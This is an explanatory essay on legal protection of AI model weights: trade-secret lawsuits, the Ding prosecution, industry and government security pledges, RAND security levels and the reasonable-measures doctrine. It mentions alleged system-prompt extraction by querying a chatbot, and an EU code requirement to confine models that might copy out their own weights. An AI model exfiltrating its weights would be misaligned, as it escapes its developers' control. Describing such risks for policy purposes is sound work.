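A related question is whether a competitor can steal a secret by querying a product through its public interface. OpenEvidence raised it in a suit over its system prompt, filed in federal court in Massachusetts against Pathway Medical and its chief medical officer, Louis Mullie. OpenEvidence accused them of using stolen credentials and dozens of malicious queries over many months to take OpenEvidence's secrets and build a "copycat" platform. Besides trade-secret theft, the complaint alleged computer fraud, circumvention of copy protection, breach of contract and unfair competition.

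Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) described only a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot revealed nothing. Pathway argued that the complaint alleged only attempts, and that OpenEvidence had not identified its secret because it had not shown the judge the prompt, even under seal. Pathway also noted that Anthropic publishes its own system prompts. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway also said that questioning a public interface is lawful reverse engineering.

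Mullie's registration complicated that defense. OpenEvidence asks American users for a federal provider number, and it alleged that Mullie, a Canadian doctor who has none, entered an invalid one. Pathway replied that he had used his real name and that OpenEvidence's staff had done the same thing on Pathway's site. If the judge had found misrepresentation, reverse engineering might have been a weak defense, as it might be for distillation through fraudulent accounts.

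The judge never had to decide, because OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after a larger company, Doximity, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence intended to pursue the same allegations in a separate suit against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). Gershenson and Pope conclude in *Will AI Upend IP?* (2026) that the Pathway case raised the main issues and left them unanswered. OpenEvidence and Doximity settled a year later (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

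### xAI v. OpenAI

Employees can also take secrets with them when they leave. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so a company there that loses engineers to a rival has few options besides a trade-secret suit. Beck Reed Riden cites a count of 1,552 new federal trade-secret cases in 2025, a record and about 20 percent more than the year before.

One of these was xAI's suit against OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed it in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that the complaint pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). Some of the employees might have stolen from xAI, but the suit was against their new employer.

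The new complaint focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had worked on the later stages of training for Grok 4. While OpenAI was recruiting him, Li gave a presentation about his work. xAI alleged that his slides contained training recipes and notes on which methods had worked best, and that the first page was marked "confidential". OpenAI has said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing (Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026)).

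Lin rejected both of xAI's theories in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, dated June 15, 2026. The first theory was that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets by asking for the presentation and then staying interested in him. Lin thought the request was routine. Continued interest could count against OpenAI only if its engineers knew, or should have known, that they had heard trade secrets.

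xAI relied on the "confidential" label to prove that knowledge. For the label to do so, Li would have had to show it or read it aloud, and the complaint did not say that he had. The engineers would have had to take it as referring to xAI's information, when Li also had an agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private. They would then have had to recognize the contents as trade secrets, as opposed to merely sensitive material. Lin found an obvious innocent explanation at every step and no alleged facts to exclude it. She contrasted an earlier case in which the defendant had received a technical report bearing Genentech's name and the words "Internal Only".

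xAI's other theory was that Li's disclosure was itself misappropriation by OpenAI. It failed for the same lack of knowledge, and Lin added that it would have failed anyway. At most OpenAI had received the information passively, and she read "acquisition" in the federal act as requiring active conduct. This is the more contestable part of the ruling. xAI cited a Ninth Circuit decision under Idaho law that had used a dictionary definition of acquiring as coming into possession, and Lin answered only that the definition did not settle the matter.

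She refused to let xAI amend its complaint because it had already had its chances. xAI had asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence from other litigation, but she held that a plaintiff must investigate before it sues. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees, which the act allows when someone brings a claim in bad faith.

The ruling gives weights more protection than training methods. An interviewer can hear about a rival's training methods without realizing that they are secret, but a company could hardly receive terabytes of a competitor's weights without noticing. Running those weights would count as use, which is misappropriation even if receiving them was not.

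Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on July 10, 2026, concerns consumer hardware and makes more specific allegations than xAI's. According to Beck Reed Riden, Apple alleges that a former engineer used a company laptop he had failed to return to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief told candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. Apple has yet to prove any of this, but it has described active taking, which xAI did not.

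### The Linwei Ding prosecution

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

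Ding took files describing Google's AI chips, its networking cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine for training and running models. The Justice Department does not mention model weights in its account. A buyer of the files would still have had to build the equipment and train a model.

In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions for insufficient evidence. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government. The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according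 to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller also reports a fine of $2,500, which Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts at $25,000.

The same distinction would probably apply to an engineer who took weights to a private company in China. Prosecutors could prove theft from the copying and the engineer's plans for the file, but to prove espionage they would need evidence about a government.

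### Remedies and their limits

Ding could have received up to ten years in prison on each theft count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and a $5 million fine for an individual (The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). Companies can face larger fines, up to three times the value of the secret for theft. These penalties may deter an employee who fears losing a career, but they do much less to deter a foreign intelligence service. The developer also cannot start a prosecution itself.

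In a civil suit, the owner will usually first want an injunction, which can order the defendant to stop using the weights, return them and delete its copies. The federal act does not allow a judge to keep an engineer out of a new job merely because of what she knows. Owners sometimes ask for much more than deletion. OpenEvidence, for example, sought the destruction of Pathway's "products, services, and offerings". The European directive also lets courts order the destruction of files that contain a secret, and it leaves criminal penalties to national governments.

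Damages under the American act cover the owner's actual loss plus any further gain to the defendant, or else a reasonable royalty. A judge can add up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was willful and malicious. The obvious measure for stolen weights is the training cost that the thief avoided, but courts differ on whether an owner can recover it. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out an award of about $285 million in avoided development costs because the owner still had its secret and an injunction had stopped the defendant from using it. By that reasoning, a developer that catches a thief early might recover little of what it spent on the model.

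In extraordinary circumstances, the act also allows a court to order seizure without warning the defendant. The owner must show, among other things, that the defendant would evade an ordinary order and would probably hide or destroy the material. The owner must also describe what should be seized and, as far as possible, where it is. Seizure could work well against an engineer who has the weights on a drive in her apartment, but it is of little use once she has sent them to a server in another country.

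Federal law applies to some conduct abroad, if the offender is an American person or company or if an act that furthered the offense took place in the United States. Sending queries to American servers might count as such an act. Collecting from a defendant with no American assets would be harder. Tishler told the New York Times that it would be "very challenging" to address Chinese distillation through a US court.

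None of these remedies can retrieve a copied file. A judge can jail a defendant who lies about deleting the weights, but cannot find a copy that nobody has disclosed. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* observed that Google's material was gone whichever statute applied to Ding. Once copies of a stolen model circulate widely enough, the developer can still sue the thief but has no trade-secret claim against people who download the weights later.

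## What companies have promised about securing weights

No court can retrieve a copied file, so a developer has to protect its weights mainly by preventing copying. Most of the leading companies' public promises to do so go back to one paragraph that seven of them agreed with the Biden administration in July 2023. Governments later reused its wording in an international code, a summit pledge and two state laws, and the companies wrote their own security frameworks. Outsiders still have very little evidence of how well any company keeps these promises.

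### The 2023 White House commitment

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight commitments for AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the third commitment, the companies promise to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from both hackers and insiders. The document itself sets no penalty for breaking this promise. The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

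The companies promised to treat the weights as "core intellectual property for their business". The wording is legally loose, since weights are protected mainly as trade secrets. In practice, the promise sets a relative standard. A company must protect its weights as well as its other most valuable assets, so one that protects everything badly could still comply.

The companies also promised to limit access to people "whose job function requires it", which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. This would exclude a salesperson, but it is less clear what it means for a researcher who experiments on the model every day. She needs to run the model but rarely needs a copy of the weights that she could take away. The commitment uses "access" for both running the model and copying its weights, and each company decides which jobs require it.

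To guard against people who do have access, the companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection they give "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Such a program looks for warning signs, such as an employee copying unusual amounts of data. The benchmark is again the company's own practice, which may not be very good. Google's protections, for example, did not stop Linwei Ding from copying its trade secrets.

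The last promise concerns "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment". The words "working with" matter because encryption protects a file in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The word "appropriately" weakens the promise because the companies named no attacker the environment should withstand and no technical standard it should meet. They said its purpose was to reduce "the risk of unsanctioned release", which fits a leak onto file-sharing networks better than theft by an intelligence service that would keep the file to itself.

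### Which weights the commitment covers

The commitment's heading refers to "proprietary and unreleased" weights, but the explanation under it refers only to "unreleased" ones, and neither word is defined. "Unreleased" could describe a model that customers cannot use yet, or weights that outsiders cannot download. In July 2023, GPT-4 was unreleased only in the second sense. Under the first meaning, a company's promise to secure a model's weights would end when it launched the model, just as the weights spread to more servers.

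The second sense is more plausible. "Unreleased" describes the weights, not the product, and the White House announcement of the September signatories said it was vital that weights "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". On that reading, "proprietary" adds little. It might exclude weights that a company holds but does not own, such as a customer's model on a cloud company's servers, but the document does not make this clear.

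A second limit, which excludes far more, is that the July commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 given as examples of that frontier. Within days CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded every system no more capable than GPT-4. The commitments therefore did not cover the weights of any model then on the market.

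How much the companies promised about later models depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the commitment covers nearly every frontier model since. If it means the frontier at any given time, a company's obligation to guard a model could lapse when a rival releases a better one, even if the weights are still secret and dangerous. The list of named models supports the July 2023 reading.

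For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to the most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment. This was sensible for a company such as Adobe or Salesforce, which might never have trained a model beyond the industry frontier. But the new wording would be absurd if the date of comparison moved forward over time. A company's best model would become its "current most advanced" as soon as it was finished, and would then fall out of scope because it is not more powerful than itself.

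### A promise to share in the same document

In the second commitment, the companies promised to work toward sharing information with each other and with governments on subjects including safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Each company also agreed to establish or join a forum for this purpose.

The two commitments are mostly compatible, because a developer can warn a government that its model helps with cyberattacks without handing over any weights. They are in tension when the information concerns security itself. A useful account of an attempted theft would describe the defenses the thief got past, which a developer might prefer to keep secret. The commitment to share information does not specifically mention thefts of weights, although its reference to "emerging risks and threats" is broad enough to include them.

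The September text also added the condition, absent from the July version, that sharing through the forum must be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". A company that signed the September text could therefore withhold information covered by an NDA with a customer and still keep its promise to the White House.

One such forum is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. According to the association's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The agreement is among companies, so a member's participation does not by itself inform the public.

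### The G7 code and the Seoul commitments

In October 2023 the G7 governments issued voluntary guidance for developers of advanced AI, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Action 6 repeats much of the White House wording, including the comparison with trade secrets. It improves on that wording by extending security to algorithms, servers and datasets, and by asking developers to manage known vulnerabilities and review their security regularly. It also adds "unauthorized access" to the risks that a secure environment should reduce, which plainly covers a thief who never publishes the file. But it drops the reference to job functions, and it mentions limiting access to "proprietary and unreleased" weights only as an example of what an insider-threat program might do.

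Action 4 of the G7 code also calls for information sharing, though reporting "should safeguard intellectual property rights". Developers signed the White House commitments individually but not the G7 code, so it is harder to hold any one of them to the code.

Sixteen companies signed the next text, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included developers from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, none of which had signatories to the White House commitments. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as kept by the policy archive AGORA, the companies affirm a list of "current best practices" that includes safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The phrase first appeared in the White House commitments ten months earlier, and the Seoul text repeats it without resolving its ambiguity.

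The more important new promise at Seoul was to publish a safety framework. Each company would explain how it planned to keep severe risks within limits, including by "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights". It would set risk thresholds in advance and, in the extreme, would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The definition of frontier AI also included models that matched the most advanced ones, so the promise was no longer limited to models that surpassed all others.

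The companies agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carried this out, unless publishing the information would increase the risks or reveal "sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. This exception is narrower than a general right to keep business secrets because a company is supposed to weigh the commercial harm against the public benefit, though each company makes that judgment itself. A developer could reasonably refuse to publish a map of the network that holds its weights, but it would have a harder time justifying silence about whether it has an insider-threat program.

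Under the commitments, a company that withholds details from the public "should still share" them with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate". The commitments do not define a trusted actor beyond that example or specify what the government should receive. Belfield (2025) quotes the clause at the start of *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* and addresses these omissions.

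### Security duties in European and American law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025. The experts who led the drafting of its security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations, as they explain in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

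The code is far more specific than the earlier promises. In Zacherl's (2025) unofficial copy of the *Code of Practice*, a provider must first set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out, including its own insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. The term "appropriately secure" left open which attackers to keep out. The provider must then adopt measures that meet the goal.

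For unreleased weights, those measures include a register of every device and location that stores a copy, and alerts when someone copies the weights to a device the provider does not manage. The provider must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory for legitimate use. Where appropriate, it should run the model in hardware that isolates the weights even during use. It must review which people and programs have access at least every six months, and check the backgrounds of staff who could gain access. The code also requires providers to guard against the model itself as a possible insider threat, by confining it in ways that make it harder for it to copy out its own weights.

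A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase in measures as its models become more capable. It must explain its choices in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. It may redact the report only where national security law requires.

The code's duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Each time a company such as Moonshot publishes stronger weights, the duty may stop covering some older closed models, although their owners may still have commercial reasons to guard them. Comparing capabilities is also difficult, because one model can be worse than another overall but better at finding software flaws.

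California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach protecting "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The act drops the word "proprietary" and still doesn't define "unreleased". The word "modification" extends the requirement to tampering, such as planting a hidden weakness in the model.

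The act sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. A developer that fails to follow its framework, or makes materially false or misleading statements about following it, faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In 2023, a company could ignore its own pledge without breaking any law written to enforce it. The legislature found that voluntary frameworks had already become an industry best practice but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. Developers may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, so the public version may contain little about how the weights are protected.

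The companies intended to keep the White House commitments only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. A large developer could therefore argue that the California act ended its promise on weights in January 2026. A critic could answer that the act requires developers to describe their security practices, while the promise was to restrict access and detect insider threats.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same clause on weights as California's law, except that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" their security, while California asks how it "approaches" it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework requirements identical. Companies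 will probably write one document for both states, but a New York official would have firmer grounds than a California one to object to a vague paragraph about "industry-standard controls." Penalties in New York can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study of weight security provides a scale for comparing companies' security, which none of these texts does. It ranks defenses by the strongest attacker they would probably stop.

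| Security level | Attackers the defenses should probably stop | Approximate resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies and similar institutions | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
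| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The resources in the table are upper limits for one operation, and the more capable attackers also start with better tools and infrastructure. Each level is therefore many times harder to reach than the one before, and a company that stops every criminal group could still lose its weights to a government.

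The EU code borrows from RAND's scale. Its glossary describes an attacker that closely matches RAND's third level. This attacker has major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the target, and spends several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The code also lists the RAND study as guidance that providers can use when explaining their security to the AI Office. A provider must consider any attacker it expects, but it does not automatically have to plan for a determined foreign intelligence service.

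A security level is defined by the attackers a company's defenses can stop, so a company cannot reach SL3 just by buying the equipment on a list. Someone has to test whether the defenses would stop the attackers SL3 covers. RAND warned that sufficient security might require investments "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be".

### Where company frameworks stand

By March 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models. These policies commonly cover security for weights. Typically, a developer defines a dangerous capability, tests each model for it, and promises stronger security once a model has it.

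Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework matched capability levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced that approach (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, explains that the company now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, with bad results for safety. GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example of a safeguard affected by this reasoning.

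Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the safeguards of ASL-3, the company's third tier, still apply to its models and that security must now cover insider threats. The industry recommendations include RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic has therefore endorsed SL4 as a goal without promising to reach it alone. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

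Part of Anthropic's explanation is that the highest level of protection may be more than any company can achieve. According to Learn Anthropic, an unofficial copy of the February post, the post cites RAND's judgment that robust defense against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community.

The argument about competitors has some merit. If three companies have equally capable models and one guards its weights much better, a thief can steal the capability from either of the others, so the public gains less from the first company's spending on security. But every company could use this argument to justify waiting for the others. It also applies poorly to a company whose model is clearly ahead, since a thief cannot get the same capability elsewhere.

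The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale. It recommended security around SL2 for models that reached its first misuse thresholds, and around SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead required its own "High" standard of security once a model reached a "High" level of dangerous capability, and did not assign that standard a RAND level. The two companies' categories do not correspond exactly. They are also targets that the companies set for themselves, so a framework's use of "SL4" does not show whether an SL4 attacker would fail.

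### What the public evidence measures

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic check of the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 52 percent, and the best, including OpenAI, scored 83 percent.

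Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17 percent. Its three indicators were cybersecurity practices for weights, an insider-threat detection program, and limits on who can access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero, among them Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and Apple. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and no company met all three. Only Anthropic had disclosed an insider-threat program. OpenAI and Microsoft earned their points for secure research environments and access controls.

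A zero means that the researchers found no public document from the company that they considered sufficient, so the company may still have protected its weights. The researchers did not inspect servers, interview security staff or use press reports. Apart from the sixth commitment, on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything about their compliance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may stay silent about its defenses for security reasons. Conversely, a company with a well-written policy scores a point even if its engineers routinely ignore it.

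The average is also low partly because of which companies signed. Wang and colleagues note that the commitment is a poor fit for companies that largely do not develop models, yet such companies received zeros for it. On watermarking, by contrast, many companies got full marks because they made no audio or images to watermark. Meta's zero is hard to interpret because it published the weights of its main Llama models and so had less to keep secret. The 17 percent average represents eight points out of a possible 48, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum earned all eight. Those six averaged 44 percent, which is much higher but still poor for companies that had made the promise publicly.

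At least one company met each indicator, and the data support Wang and colleagues' more modest conclusion that others could probably disclose as much without helping thieves. Confirming that an insider-threat program exists, for example, would give an attacker almost no help. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance and require companies to publish it. They gave credit for sharing nonpublic information with government only to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

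Later assessments are not much more reassuring, although they do not repeat this measurement. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry over time, according to the study. Seven of the twelve companies assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might have checked whether staff followed the written policy.

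In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety". It based this judgment on a gap between the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI and those companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The gap is a reason to distrust promises in general, but weak evidence about how well companies secure weights. A company can lobby against regulation and still guard its weights very carefully, because losing them would cost it money.

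The reports that providers send to the EU's AI Office should contain better evidence, because providers must explain in them which attackers their defenses are meant to stop and how. But the AI Office must treat the reports as confidential, and the code only requires providers to publish summaries, where necessary.

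## How security pledges bear on the legal test of reasonable measures

A developer that sues over stolen weights must prove that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret, and the defendant's lawyers will look for gaps in its security. The court would probably treat the developer's voluntary security pledges as one piece of evidence among many, rather than as the standard the developer had to meet. A developer that breaks those pledges probably has more to fear from regulators than from losing its trade secret.

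### How courts judge precautions

The Defend Trade Secrets Act does not define reasonable measures, and judges have mostly interpreted the term in cases about more ordinary secrets than model weights. Sachdev (2025), in *"Reasonable [Cybersecurity] Measures" for Digital Trade Secrets*, notes that judges tend to discuss precautions in broad terms. They may refer to "a firewall", for instance, although firewalls vary widely in type and quality.

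A leading opinion concerns Rockwell Graphic Systems, which made printing presses for newspapers. Rockwell hired outside machine shops to make some of the spare parts, so it had to give them drawings that showed how. It kept the originals in a vault and required its 200 engineers and the machine shops to sign confidentiality agreements. But engineers and shops could make copies, and Rockwell did not enforce its rule that shops return drawings after finishing an order. Tens of thousands of copies were in circulation. After 100 of the drawings turned up at a competitor, DEV Industries, Rockwell sued, but the trial judge threw out the suit because he thought Rockwell's efforts at secrecy were too weak.

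In 1991 the Seventh Circuit reversed the lower court in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries*. Judge Posner wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security", and weighed the benefit of each extra precaution against its cost in lost work as well as money. If Rockwell had banned copying, for example, a team of engineers would have had to share a single drawing.

Posner also explained why precautions matter legally. An owner's heavy spending on secrecy shows that the secret is valuable. It also makes theft a more likely explanation when the secret turns up at a competitor, because the competitor would have had few lawful ways to get it. Weighing all this takes estimates from people who know the field, so he thought a judge should decide without a trial whether precautions were reasonable only in an extreme case.

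An example with invented numbers shows how the balance works. Suppose a developer's weights are worth $1 billion to it, and the chance of theft in any year is 2 percent. A new control, such as requiring two people to approve every copy, would cut the chance to 1 percent:

expected saving = (0.02 − 0.01) × $1 billion = $10 million a year

If the control costs $3 million a year, including the time researchers lose waiting for approval, a careful owner would adopt it. At $25 million, the owner could reasonably skip it. In practice nobody knows the 2 percent figure, and Posner admitted that a court cannot answer the question as precisely as he posed it. Skipping one worthwhile control also does not by itself decide the case. IPWatchdog's *The Fragile Nature of Trade Secrets* (2020) quotes the Tenth Circuit's view, in *Hertz v. Luzenac*, that efforts are not unreasonable just because the owner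 could have done something else.

The Fifth Circuit had taken a similar view in 1970 in *E.I. du Pont v. Christopher*, also in the WIPO database. An unidentified client had hired two photographers to fly over a methanol plant that DuPont was building in Texas, which was still open to the sky. DuPont said that a skilled person could work out its secret process from their 16 photographs. The photographers replied that they had not trespassed or broken any aviation rule, but the court held that they had used improper means. It reasoned that DuPont would have had to spend an enormous sum to protect the unfinished plant from a "school boy's trick", and that "an impenetrable fortress is an unreasonable requirement". An owner might have to build ordinary fences and roofs, but it need not guard against "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable".

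Owners fail the reasonable measures test when they have done almost nothing to protect their information. In *Abrasic 90 v. Weldcote*, according to Winston & Strawn's *Federal Court Rules That Companies Must Adequately Protect Their Information*, the plaintiff had not encrypted its files, protected them with passwords, labeled them confidential, or limited access to employees who needed them. The judge found it especially telling that the company protected its supposed secrets no better than its other information. A Massachusetts court went a little further in *Koch Acton v. Koller*. According to Finnegan's summary, it held that a password on a cloud storage account was generally not enough by itself where employees had signed no confidentiality agreements and knew of no confidentiality policy.

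The bar is lower still early in a lawsuit. In *Samuel Sherbrooke Corporate, Ltd v. Mayer* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit let an insurance company's case over pricing software proceed when the company had alleged only that employees signed contracts with confidentiality and invention clauses, though a jury might later want more. In July 2026 a federal judge in Virginia let WeightPack's case against an employee proceed. Crowell & Moring's *No Employee NDA?* (2026) reports that WeightPack had never asked the employee to sign an NDA, but had alleged passwords, a locked server room, a rule that staff use only company devices, and prompt cancellation of accounts when people left. The judge considered these measures together and did not treat the missing NDA as fatal to the case.

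### Whether the pledges set the standard

Courts consider industry practice when they decide what is reasonable, which is the basis for the argument that the pledges have become a de facto legal standard. On this view, the pledges record what the leading AI developers do, so a developer that does less has failed to take reasonable measures and risks losing its trade secret. Similar predictions are common when an industry adopts voluntary rules. For example, Security Magazine quoted the accounting firm PwC as saying that the voluntary cybersecurity framework of NIST, a US standards agency, might become the de facto standard and influence legal definitions.

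The practitioners' guide *Protecting Trade Secrets* lists industry practice among the factors courts consider, along with the nature and value of the information. A 1996 House of Representatives report on the Economic Espionage Act, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies 'Reasonable Efforts' Standard for DTSA Trade Secret Protection*, accepted that reasonable measures in one industry may differ significantly from those in another. Expert witnesses usually provide the evidence of industry practice. In *Capital One v. Sykes*, which Sachdev discusses, an expert testified that the bank's protection of its customer lists was in line with industry standards.

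Experts can also disagree about what industry practice is. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Addresses Trade-Secret Protection When Startups Pitch to Venture Capital Investors* (2026) describes a 2026 California case in which a satellite communications startup, Neuron Space, had sent investors confidential photographs without an NDA. The startup's expert testified that venture capitalists would not pass such material on, and the other side's expert testified that they generally do not treat it as confidential. The judge left the dispute for trial.

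An owner that took no precautions of its own cannot rely on industry custom. According to JD Supra, the owner in *Dryco v. ABM* argued that it needed no specific measures because everyone in its industry kept such information confidential, and the court rejected this argument. Some courts have also required precautions that "go beyond normal business practices", a phrase that Taft's *Best Practices for the Safeguarding of Company Trade Secrets* quotes from the *Abrasic* decision.

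The Tenth Circuit used similar language in a 2025 case, *Snyder v. Beam Technologies*. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* reads the decision as demanding several layers of protection, but the facts were more extreme than that reading suggests. Snyder had emailed a list of more than 40,000 insurance brokers to several colleagues with no password or confidentiality label, then told the chief executive he had meant to share it. "Normal" in these cases seems to mean the care a company takes with any business document. A developer that follows its industry's custom for guarding weights could still be taking much more care than that.

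The claim that the pledges record what developers do is much weaker, because a pledge records only what a company said it would do. Wang and colleagues gave companies an average score of 17 percent for weight security, but they based it only on what the companies published, so it cannot prove an industry custom. A court would want testimony about actual practice from people who run security at several developers, and the pledges would add little to it.

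The wording of the pledges makes them still less useful. A jury asked whether a developer kept its weights in an "appropriately secure environment" would have to decide what was appropriate, which is hardly easier than deciding what was reasonable. The more definite promise, to limit access to people whose jobs require it, largely repeats a precaution that courts already look for. The specific measures in the EU's Code of Practice could be more useful to an expert witness.

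The companies that signed the Seoul commitments called their safeguards "best practices", which may be a higher standard than the law requires. In *Proofpoint, Inc. et al v. Vade Secure, Incorporated et al* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the owners of the alleged secrets wanted to exclude a cybersecurity expert, Anthony Ferrante, for judging them by best practices. The judge let him testify because Ferrante had relied on more basic precautions and had himself placed best practices "a step above reasonable measures". A developer that missed a best practice could cite that statement to argue that its measures were still reasonable.

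Security professionals use "best practice" more loosely, however. Sachdev notes that the US cybersecurity agency's page on best practices covers strong passwords and software updates, which it describes as basics. An expert would therefore have to explain whether an insider-threat program is a basic measure or goes beyond the basics. It is hard to see the program as an optional extra for a company whose most valuable asset could fit on a portable drive.

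Even a developer that plainly fell short of a pledge would probably keep its trade secret. A developer might have no insider-threat program but still encrypt the weights, restrict access to them, and bind its staff and cloud hosts to confidentiality. Under the reasoning in *Rockwell* and *WeightPack*, a jury could easily find those measures reasonable as a whole. The missing program would help the defendant, whose lawyer could ask why the company had told the White House it would have one, but this lapse would be much less serious than the near-total failure in *Abrasic*.

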